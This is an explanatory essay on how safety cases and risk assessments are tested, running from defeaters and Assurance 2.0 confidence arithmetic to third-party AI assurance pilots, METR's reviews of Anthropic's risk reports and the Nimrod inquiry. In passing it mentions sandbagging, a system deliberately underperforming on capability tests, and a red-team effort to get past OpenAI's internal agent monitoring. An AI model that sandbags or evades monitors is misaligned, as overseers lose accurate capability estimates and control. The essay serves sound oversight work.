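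Many of the problems in the ASSURANCE exercise would have been visible in a single report, without six other estimates for comparison. A reviewer could have noticed that "catastrophic rupture" had no clear definition, or that an analysis assumed constant use of a pipe that carried ammonia for only part of the year. But a second analysis is better at exposing choices that look reasonable until another team makes a different one, such as which of two published failure rates to use.

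A report can also have none of the flaws on the list and still be wrong, for instance because nobody yet knows about the main danger. Rae and colleagues checked their list against peer reviews of real assessments and their own industrial experience, which is evidence that the flaws occur in practice. They assigned the flaws to levels by their own judgement of how much damage each does, and they describe the model as a hypothesis that still needs evaluation. One useful test would be to have two reviewers separately check the same report against the list, then calculate kappa for the flaws they find.

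## Testing the argument for gaps and putting numbers on confidence

Besides searching a report for the general flaws that Rae and colleagues list, reviewers can check the logic of its argument and the evidence behind it. An argument can pass either check and fail the other. To check the logic, reviewers ask whether the main claim would have to be true if all the claims below it were. To check the evidence, they ask whether the tests and documents at the bottom of the argument support the claims that rely on them.

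### A case that an AI system cannot help hackers

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument in enough detail for readers to check it in both ways. This is an argument that the system lacks the ability to cause the harm, even without safeguards. In 2024, developers mostly relied on arguments of this kind, often without writing them down.

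The main claim is that releasing the system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. It is supported by the claims that the system would not help people carry out known kinds of attack and that it poses no risk of new kinds. For known kinds, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target, and tests at least those that demand the least skill. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert" wants to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer gives the system security puzzles like those in Cybench. If the system scores no higher than a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up, the developer concludes that it cannot raise a non-expert to that level.

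Even if every test result is accurate, the main claim does not follow, because already skilled criminals might use the system to attack ten times as many companies. Goemans and colleagues accept that a fuller account of uplift would have to include larger or more frequent attacks. They also assume that risks which are acceptable separately are acceptable together. If there were 20 ways to cause harm and each carried a risk just below the limit, the total could be almost 20 times the limit.

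Even if the logic is perfect, the evidence could be weak, because the puzzles may have little in common with attacks on real networks. The evaluators may also have failed to bring out the system's full ability, for instance by not giving it the tools a criminal would. A more speculative possibility is sandbagging, in which a system deliberately does badly on a test.

The developer offers evidence that it will monitor for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case if it finds any, and take the system offline in an emergency. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the safety case links this evidence directly to the claim, with no argument explaining how the evidence supports it. The problem goes beyond notation, because an attempt to supply the missing argument shows that it had to contain a lot.

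Barrett and colleagues attempted this with invented details. In their example, monitoring detects any new kind of attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within five more, and takes the system offline within another one, so the whole process takes at most seven days. No new kind of attack in the example has ever caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection, so they infer that an attack using AI will not do so either.

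The seven-day limit follows only if no time passes between the steps. Barrett and colleagues add this condition as a "side-claim", a statement of what must be true for a step in the reasoning to work. The argument still leaves out any damage the attack does before it is detected, because the historical claim counts damage from the moment of detection, while the seven-day limit includes up to a day before it. Taking the system offline would also not stop malicious software that was already spreading.

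The developer has tested its shutdown procedure successfully, but a drill does not show that executives would follow it if that meant losing sales.

### Searching for defeaters

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types of defeater by where a reviewer attacks the argument. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a report that a non-expert has used the system to break into a power company. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the quality of the evidence, for example because the evaluators made mistakes in scoring. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if accurate, does not support the claim. For instance, the scores may be correct but have little bearing on real attacks.

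Goemans and colleagues list eight defeaters of their own argument, six of which appear below.

| Reason for doubt | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| New kinds of attack could do harm before the developer reacts | Left for a full safety case |
| Developers have strong incentives not to shut a system down | Left for a full safety case |
| Governments may keep some methods of attack secret | Work with national security authorities |
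| Evaluators may choose tasks that the system does badly | Have outsiders check the choice of tasks |
| Evaluators may not know the best ways to improve the system's performance | Set cautious thresholds |
| States may have better training data than the evaluators | Set cautious thresholds |

They also assume some claims of completeness, including that poor testing and sandbagging are the only important ways a test could understate the system's ability.

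#### Who looks for them

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend three rounds of looking for gaps, first by the team itself, then by colleagues who did not work on the case, and then by outsiders. The team revises the argument after each round. Like prosecutors, the challengers have the job of finding fault, and their bias should roughly cancel the developer's. This works in court partly because each side can examine the other's evidence. An outside reviewer who sees only what the developer chooses to share is in a weaker position.

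Outsiders can find serious problems. Barrett and colleagues describe an external review that found a missile defence system might launch by accident. A person involved in challenging the safety case said this was partly because the reviewers had not set out to confirm that the system was safe.

A success like this does not show how many defeaters reviewers miss, but a developer could estimate that by planting 20 flaws in a copy of the argument. If its reviewers found only 12, they would probably miss many of the real flaws too, provided the planted ones were about as hard to spot. Barrett and colleagues suggest using language models to help find defeaters, and a developer could test a model in the same way before relying on it.

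Comparing the lists of two reviewers who work separately gives a rough estimate of how many defeaters both have missed. If one finds 12 defeaters, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, then the first reviewer found 60% of the second's defeaters. This suggests that the first reviewer also found about 60% of all the defeaters, which would make the total about 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because some defeaters are hard for everyone to see.

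#### What happens to a defeater

The team investigates each defeater and either refutes or confirms it. If they confirm it, they have to change the system or the argument. Until they resolve the defeater, the claim it challenges is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on that one, up to the main claim.

The team may also accept a minor problem as a residual doubt, after showing that the risk is small enough. The number of such doubts matters, since ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks software might be acceptable where a hundred would not.

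Barrett and colleagues found this hard to apply to new kinds of attack. The developer monitors for these attacks because it cannot predict them. If it accepts a residual doubt about the monitoring, it has to estimate the harm from attacks the monitoring might miss, which requires predicting them.

#### Whether resolving a defeater raises confidence

In eliminative argumentation, confidence in a claim grows as people list and resolve reasons to doubt it, called defeaters. One proposal expresses confidence as the number of defeaters resolved and the number raised, such as 8 out of 10. Diemert and colleagues point out that the method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. On the opposing view, resolving a defeater only restores the confidence people had before anyone raised it. Barrett and colleagues leave open which view is right.

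How much ruling out a problem should raise an assessor's confidence depends on whether the assessor had already allowed for it. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in a claim, and four of the ten percentage points of doubt come from the possibility that the puzzles are unrealistic. If an investigation rules this out, confidence rises to 90/96, or about 94%. Another assessor is also 90% confident but has never considered that the puzzles might be unrealistic. Hearing the objection might lower this assessor's confidence to 86%, and ruling out the objection would return it to 90%.

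Counting defeaters does not capture this. A team could improve its score by raising and resolving trivial doubts, and a score of 9 out of 10 means little if the unresolved defeater is fatal. Finding many serious, unexpected problems is also a reason to suspect there are more.

### How Assurance 2.0 weighs evidence

The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging assurance arguments. In the original proposal, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the team records defeaters and their treatment in the safety case and uses these records to assess confidence. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision.

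In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) require every step of reasoning to be deductive, so that the upper claim must be true if the lower ones are. If the lower claims only make the upper one likely, they believe the step is either a fallacy or missing a sub-claim. Their software can check that every claim has something beneath it, but people must judge whether the steps make sense. The software treats each step as sound unless someone attaches a defeater, so a step that nobody has examined looks the same as one that reviewers have approved.

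When assessing evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby separate what someone measured from the useful conclusion they want to draw. During the Second World War, American planes returned from combat with 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. These figures came only from planes that had survived. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that many planes hit in the engine had not come back, so the figures did not show that the fuselage needed more armour. Similarly, the measurement "the system scored below the apprentice" needs further support before anyone can conclude that "the system cannot help a non-expert".

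Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how much the evidence changes an assessor's mind. One measure, named after the economist John Maynard Keynes, compares confidence in a claim *C* before and after seeing the evidence *E*:

Keynes measure = log [*P*(*C* given *E*) / *P*(*C*)]

If confidence rises from 50% to 90%, the measure is log 1.8, or 0.26 using base-10 logarithms. Bloomfield and Rushby call this "rather lukewarm". If confidence was already 89%, a rise to 90% gives only 0.005, because the evidence added almost nothing.

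Another measure, which the mathematician I. J. Good used in wartime codebreaking, compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

Good measure = log [*P*(*E* given *C*) / *P*(*E* given not *C*)]

Suppose an incapable system has a 98% chance of a low score on the puzzles. A capable system might have a 49% chance of a low score if the evaluators make little effort to bring out its abilities. A low score is then only twice as likely from an incapable system as from a capable one, and the measure is 0.3. If thorough testing reduces the 49% to 9.8%, a low score is ten times as likely from an incapable system, and the measure is 1.

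Repeating the same kind of test adds little evidence. A system that has failed one set of puzzles will probably fail a similar set. A different kind of test, such as a trial in which novices use the system, is more informative because its result is harder to predict from the puzzle results. Assurance 2.0 does not specify how much weight the evidence must have, so assessors have to choose a threshold for each system.

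### How small doubts add up

Once assessors have accepted the logic and the evidence, they can estimate how likely each part of the argument is to hold and combine the estimates, which may come from human or simulated experts. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby proposed two ways to combine them, and Barrett and colleagues tried both on the seven-day claim. That claim has seven components: three items of evidence, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim that no time passes between the steps.

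The product method multiplies the seven probabilities. If each is 95%, the result is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the chances of being wrong, so seven doubts of 5% make 35%, which leaves 65%.

To be 95% confident in the seven-day claim, assessors must be more than 99% confident in each of its seven components. With the product method, each component needs a probability of 99.27%, the seventh root of 0.95. With the sum of doubts, the seven doubts can total at most 5%, so each component needs 1 − 0.05/7, or 99.29%.

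| Confidence in each of seven components | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21% | 0% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93.2% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95.2% | 95.1% |

Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be 99.3% sure that, for example, executives will shut the system down in time. With their illustrative figures, the product method gave about 20%. The other method gave zero because the doubts added up to more than 100%. The seven-day claim is also only a small part of the whole case. An argument with 500 components, the size of a large industrial one, would need about 99.99% confidence in each.

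#### Which method assumes independence

The product method assumes that the components are independent, meaning that learning one holds would not change the probability of another. This is doubtful for the seven-day claim, because monitoring, revision and shutdown might share staff and a budget. The sum of doubts does not assume independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong can never exceed the sum of their separate chances, however they are related, so subtracting the sum of doubts from 1 gives a lower limit on confidence.

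If seven components each have a 5% chance of failing and no two ever fail together, confidence in the claim is 65%. If all seven always hold or fail together, it is 95%. The product method gives 70%, close to the bottom of this range, so it can be far too pessimistic when the components' failures have a common cause.

Assessors can avoid assuming that the steps are independent by estimating the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. For example, they would estimate how likely a timely shutdown is, given that the developer has detected the attack and revised the case in time. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives an exact result, however closely the steps are linked.

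#### What 95% confidence means for the risk

Even 95% confidence may be far too low for a catastrophic risk. If *P* is the probability that the argument is correct, the overall risk is

risk = *P* × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if it is not)

Suppose a developer argues that its system has a one in ten million chance per year of causing a disaster, the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. Suppose also that the chance is one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. If the developer is 95% confident in the argument, the overall risk is about one in 20,000, which is 500 times the limit. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The developer would have to be about 99.99% confident to bring the overall risk down to twice the limit.

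### Separate lines of argument

The arguments discussed so far need every component to hold. When two separate lines of argument lead to the same conclusion, either may be enough, so adding the second can raise confidence instead of lowering it. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby withdrew their general recommendation of the product and sum-of-doubts methods because both give very low figures and largely ignore how the argument is built. They now choose a formula based on how the sub-claims are related.

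One way to combine independent lines of argument is to multiply their doubts. Suppose that tests make a team 95% confident that a program contains no unreachable code, and that an automated analysis of the code makes it 90% confident. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. This relies on the two methods having different weaknesses. If the analysis could catch only problems that the tests would also catch, confidence would stay at 95%.

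Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this by multiplying the result by the team's confidence that the lines are different. If that confidence is 90%, they get about 89.5%. But the tests alone gave 95%, so adding the analysis lowered the figure. This makes little sense, because multiplying this way gives both lines no value if they overlap, even though the team would still have its test results.

Multiplying doubts can also exaggerate confidence by counting an assessor's initial belief twice. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident before seeing any evidence, and either of two independent pieces of evidence would alone raise this to 90%. Multiplying the two 10% doubts leaves 1% doubt, or 99% confidence. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives only about 95%.

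When sub-claims cover separate situations, such as different hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby take a weighted average of the confidence in each. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from other cases, including both hazards at once. If confidence in the system's safety is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, the average is 90.5%, which is a reasonable estimate of how likely the system is to be safe in whichever situation arises.

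A weighted average of confidence levels is the wrong calculation for a claim that the system is safe in every situation. For example, the claim of no unacceptable cyber risk requires the system to be safe with regard to both known and new kinds of attack. Suppose assessors are 95% confident that it is safe with regard to known kinds and 60% confident for new kinds, and they give known kinds 90% of the weight. The weighted average is 91.5%, but the chance that the system is safe with regard to both is at most 60%.

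### Graydon and Holloway's tests

The safety researchers Graydon and Holloway had already found similar faults in 12 published methods for quantifying confidence. By Bloomfield and Rushby's latest count, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or other evidential reasoning, which let an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. Five used Bayesian belief networks, and one used weighted averages of ratings.

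Diemert and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway had minimal success reproducing the methods' worked examples. Bloomfield and Rushby report instead that Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples for many of the methods, then got implausible results when they altered them.

In one example, a system is safe if its designers have eliminated every hazard on a list. With 85% confidence that the list was complete, the calculation gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence that the list was complete to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only to 86.4%, so a team that was almost certain it had missed a hazard would still have been fairly confident that the system was safe.

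In another example, a claim depended on many sub-claims, and all but one were well supported. The method still gave high confidence in the claim because the strong sub-claims outweighed the weak one. For instance, if 19 sub-claims have 99% confidence and one has 10%, their average is about 95%. But if the claim requires all 20 to be true, its probability cannot exceed 10%.

Splitting a sub-claim could also change the result. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the stronger one with ten smaller sub-claims, each at 95%, the average rose to 90.9% without any new evidence.

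Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method avoids these results. They multiply by confidence in the list of hazards, so a figure of 0.01% would reduce confidence in the system's safety to almost nothing. They consider the splitting example contrived, because dividing a set of tests into ten parts should leave less confidence in each part. They also argue that reviewers would reject an argument with a very weak sub-claim before anyone calculated an average.

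The last reply depends on reviewers rejecting weak sub-claims. They would surely reject one with 10% confidence, but they might accept one with 60%, especially if they had not yet put a number on it. An average could then hide the weakness, as it does for new kinds of cyberattack.

Graydon and Holloway also found that the people proposing these methods usually illustrated them with examples rather than testing them in controlled experiments or against historical cases. They concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby support their new method with derivations and worked examples, and show that it survives the known counterexamples. This makes it more coherent than some earlier methods, but showing that its figures are accurate would require comparing them with the later record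 of real systems.

### Whether the exercise helps if the number is not credible

Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible figures, but concluded that trying can improve a safety case. To calculate confidence in the seven-day claim, they had to write out each step and its conditions. Readers can now ask whether there might be a delay between steps, a possibility that was much harder to notice when the claim rested directly on three documents.

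In another example from Bloomfield and Rushby, which uses invented figures, a team is 98.5% confident that a piece of software is correct before testing it and 99.5% confident after it passes. Even with this high final confidence, the model shows that faulty software would pass a third of the time. The main weakness is the "test oracle", the standard by which the team decides whether each result is right. If the team first requires a specification that is easier to test against, the chance that faulty software passes falls to 13%. The team can learn from this where to improve its testing, even if the original figures are somewhat off.

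Numbers can also help identify which part of an argument most needs work. In the calculation by Barrett and colleagues, confidence in detection, revision and shutdown was 48%, 81% and 56%, which multiply to an overall confidence of about 22%. Raising detection to 80% would increase the total to 36%, while raising revision to 95% would increase it to only 26%. Neither total is a credible measure of safety, but the comparison favours spending money on detection, unless the estimates are so wrong that revision is the weaker step.

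Many of the engineers Diemert and colleagues interviewed distrusted these methods, partly because people may misuse a number once it exists. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, engineers were seriously worried about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on calculations that understated the uncertainty. Words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which failed partly because people interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently.

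The product and sum-of-doubts methods also give teams a bad incentive to leave assumptions unstated, because each claim a team adds lowers the overall confidence figure unless the team is certain of it. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise the figure to reward a more careful argument, but they decide by judgement how much to raise it. Setting a pass mark for such figures is therefore unwise.

It remains uncertain whether calculating confidence is worth the effort. The examples show that it can expose a weakness, but a team might have found the same weakness by spending that time searching for defeaters. Rae and colleagues left the same question open for risk assessment in general.

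### Safety cases that begin with the finished system

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, have a broader objection to safety cases for frontier AI. Researchers who propose them often cite their use in nuclear power and aviation, where engineers develop the safety case along with the system and update it until the system is retired. Most AI proposals concentrate instead on whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues argue that if AI researchers leave out the techniques other industries rely on, they cannot use those industries' experience as a reason to adopt safety cases.

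Feakins and colleagues compare AI models with aircraft. An aircraft is safe to fly because its engineers reduced the dangers at every stage of design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. A safety case for an AI model often rests only on the developer having looked for dangerous behaviour at the end of development and found none. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could lead to "paper safety", in which people write documents to justify a decision they have already made.

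Their alternative starts with a list of hazardous events. For each one, the developer gives evidence of what it did during development, at release and afterwards. For example, to reduce the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a developer could remove relevant material from the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, restrict access and monitor use. The published example is an outline, with "X%" in place of many of the results, so it shows what evidence a developer should collect but not whether that evidence would be convincing.

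Goemans and colleagues could reply that they set out to inform release decisions and do not consider a complete safety case feasible yet. A design history also matters less for an inability argument than for an argument about an aircraft. If a model cannot help attackers, how the developer achieved this does not affect the risk.

A model's training history helps in judging whether to believe its test results. A developer that removed material on hacking from the training data has a reason to expect low scores that does not depend on the test puzzles. If the model then scores badly, sandbagging or poor testing becomes a less likely explanation. This would be a separate line of argument that can raise confidence, but the developer has to plan for it before training the model.

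## Trial use, outside review and accident inquiries

A framework can be logical and still fail in use because staff do not understand its questions or the records it needs no longer exist. Trials and outside reviews can reveal such problems before anyone is harmed. Accident inquiries happen after the harm, but investigators can often obtain documents that no earlier reviewer saw.

### A trial on two AI systems

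*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for outside assessors and describes its trial on two real systems. Such trials are uncommon. An earlier review it cites found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

The assessors start with a table of responsibilities showing whom to ask about each stage of a system's life, from the decision to use AI to monitoring after release. They interview leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and people the system affects, and collect data, code and documents. They grade the system on a "maturity matrix" with four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For example, a team is lagging if it has not considered how people do the task today. Each topic gets one grade for how the team worked and another for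 the result. The final report gives one of four overall verdicts, one of which is that the assessors had too little access to judge.

Two members of the research team carried out the pilots. They interviewed four employees of a large private firm about a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already withdrawn. They also interviewed seven people at a large public agency about a system for allocating housing assistance, which was still being tested. The researchers used what they learned from the document tool to design the matrix, then revised the interview questions when the matrix exposed gaps in them. Only the housing pilot therefore tested something close to the finished framework.

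The interviews revealed problems that no test of the models would have found. A manager said the firm had built the document tool because the business was eager to show it was doing something with AI. A designer described the project as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model's output affected people later, but had no way to find out.

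Kim and colleagues argue that the document tool's failure would have cost less if the tool had been assessed at the planning stage. This is plausible, but the pilot cannot show it, because the staff already knew that the tool had failed. They might have been less frank or perceptive when the project began, and their managers might have ignored the assessors.

#### What did not work

The researchers did not collect either system's data, performance results or documentation. The pilots therefore tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the grading of results, which is half of the matrix. An assessor who applied the framework's verdicts strictly might have had to report inadequate access.

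Some interviewees without a technical background struggled with the questions. One user at the housing agency doubted they had been any help, and thought that people in need of housing might not understand the questions. The researchers did not interview anyone in need of housing, or any users of the document tool. Staff turnover caused further gaps, as three teams had worked on the housing model. People also found it hard to answer questions about work they had done long before.

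Six outside experts also judged the framework. Three worked or had worked for large financial companies, two were lawyers at a large car company, and one was a director of a non-profit. The researchers found them through their own contacts and referrals, gave them a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions. Most thought the framework comprehensive and easy to learn. But none had used it, so their approval is closer to a survey rating than to a trial result.

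The experts' doubts are more informative. Three thought assessors might make mistakes, partly because assessors differ in skill and judgement, and one warned that the consequences could be "quite severe". A second team could test this by grading the housing system without seeing the first team's grades. Another expert found the framework too high-level, and one thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, which would include the company's chat assistant. One of the lawyers could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment.

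The accounting firm PwC sponsors the research centre that helped fund the study. PwC sells assurance services and would benefit if more companies wanted them. Nothing in the study suggests that this influenced the findings, and the researchers published plenty of criticism, but the connection is a good reason to have independent researchers repeat the study.

Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. They say that to find out whether the framework improves AI systems, researchers would need to assign it at random, follow the systems for years and compare them with others whose teams kept to their usual practices.

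#### A template with one case study

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for safety cases. It classifies types of claim, argument and evidence, and combines them into patterns for problems that often arise with AI. In one pattern, there is no correct answer to judge the system against, so the developer argues that it is no riskier than whatever it replaces. This argument is weak if nobody has shown that the old system was safe. Another pattern deals with updates. An organisation may build a product on another company's language model, which that company can change without warning after the safety case is complete.

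Their practical test is a single case study of an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. A case study by a template's designers can show that a real system fits under the template's headings. But the designers already know what each heading means, so they are less likely to notice when one is unclear. A better test would be to have an unconnected team write a safety case from the template alone. Kim and colleagues' pilots have the same limitation, although their interviewees could at least say which questions they didn't understand.

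### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it estimates the dangers from its own models. METR has reviewed parts of several of them. One of the main subjects of METR's reviews is how much AI speeds up AI research, because a developer whose models improve faster than expected has less time to prepare safeguards.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model it had, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR criticised for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared later,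 including its own tests of the model, and would probably have rejected it if it had seen only the report.

#### The August report

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August 2026. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

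METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, but readers of the public report could not have discovered how close that estimate was to two.

The distinction had consequences for Anthropic's safety policy. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

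METR reviewed only some sections of the August report, and outside approval of one section should not reassure anyone about the others. The section on chemical and biological weapons, which METR did not review, disclosed a serious failure. Filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes.

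#### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR also made its own assessment, using Anthropic's internal data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI within the company. Brinsa reports that the scores included those of unreleased models, and that METR neither asked to try those models nor was given the chance.

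Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

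METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, employees reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these reports as very loose evidence, since a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for a model to train.

METR's October estimate does not by itself contradict Anthropic's public statement in August, because the two figures measure different things. METR compared the pace of improvement with an earlier period. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports. If the pace had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the pace without that contribution would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI would have multiplied the pace by roughly 2/1.2, or 1.7. The multiple would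 be higher if AI was already helping in the earlier period. A better reason to question the public statement is that the private version of the report was worded less confidently.

#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR states that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

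Anthropic explained that the redacted information could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full document. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December that it "broadly" agreed with METR but could not provide the missing information. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), answered the same day under the same title. Byrne accepted that there was a case for keeping commercial secrets from the public, but not from a committee that could read them in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

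Without access to Anthropic's data, a reader can check some of METR's claims only in part and others not at all.

| Claim | What METR could use | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast | Scores of released and unreleased models, and internal measures | The rough trend in the published scores of released models |
| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | Interviews and internal data | Whether the published reasons make sense |
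| "Roughly two" would have told readers of the August report more than "less than two" | The private version of the report | The public wording, and METR's account of the rest |

Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's assessment, which adds a little support because the company has seen all the evidence, but it also chose which evidence to remove. A much better check would be to give the same material to a second evaluator who had not seen METR's conclusions, which would not require Anthropic to publish secrets. The second evaluator might well reach a different figure, since METR and Anthropic's researchers both found much of the redacted evidence open to several interpretations.

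Some reviews produce findings that are easier to act on. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny, they found several weaknesses. Each is a specific fault that OpenAI can fix and the reviewers can retest. OpenAI reported repairing those that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified the repairs.

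### Independence, access and payment

METR did not take payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. It disclosed that a member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. METR also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and says they have given it access to their models and free use of them.

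SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* in September, before the assessment appeared, that METR is not meaningfully independent. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

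METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. It called the evidence in the February report inadequate, found the miscounted answer and revealed the gap between the two versions of the August report. But published criticism cannot show what reviewers decided to leave out, and METR has warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, but evaluators who need internal data still depend on whoever provides it.

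The terms of access also differed between reviews.

- For a test of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, and had ten working days to test the model itself. METR wrote the summary, and Anthropic could then edit it.
- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.
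- Six METR employees later received equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports, while Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

Anthropic could also change the plan partway through. METR had intended to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped that part before METR reached a conclusion.

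A legal duty would make it harder for developers to avoid scrutiny. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American state law of its kind. One of Kim and colleagues' experts predicted that some companies would never volunteer for an outside assessment, but the law will give those it covers no choice. How much the audits reveal will still depend on what the auditors may see and publish. If a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor also has a reason to avoid displeasing the developer.

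### The loss of a Nimrod aircraft

The loss of a British military aircraft showed that an independent adviser may add very little. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated at the government's request and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the accident.

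Haddon-Cave found that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a very hot air duct. The danger had developed in stages. The original 1960s design included part of the duct, a later upgrade extended it, and engineers added in-flight refuelling equipment in the 1980s. Together, these changes put a possible source of leaking fuel close to a duct hot enough to ignite it.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence prepared the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. Their work was the best opportunity to find the danger. They listed a fire hazard in the part of the aircraft where the accident began, but the project team misjudged it and classed it as "tolerable", although leaking fuel was a familiar problem in the fleet.

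#### Why the reviewers accepted it

When BAE Systems presented the Nimrod safety case as finished in 2004, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that the company had deliberately kept the scale of this from its customer. The customer's project team could have discovered it by reading the reports carefully, but had given the task to a fairly junior person with too little supervision.

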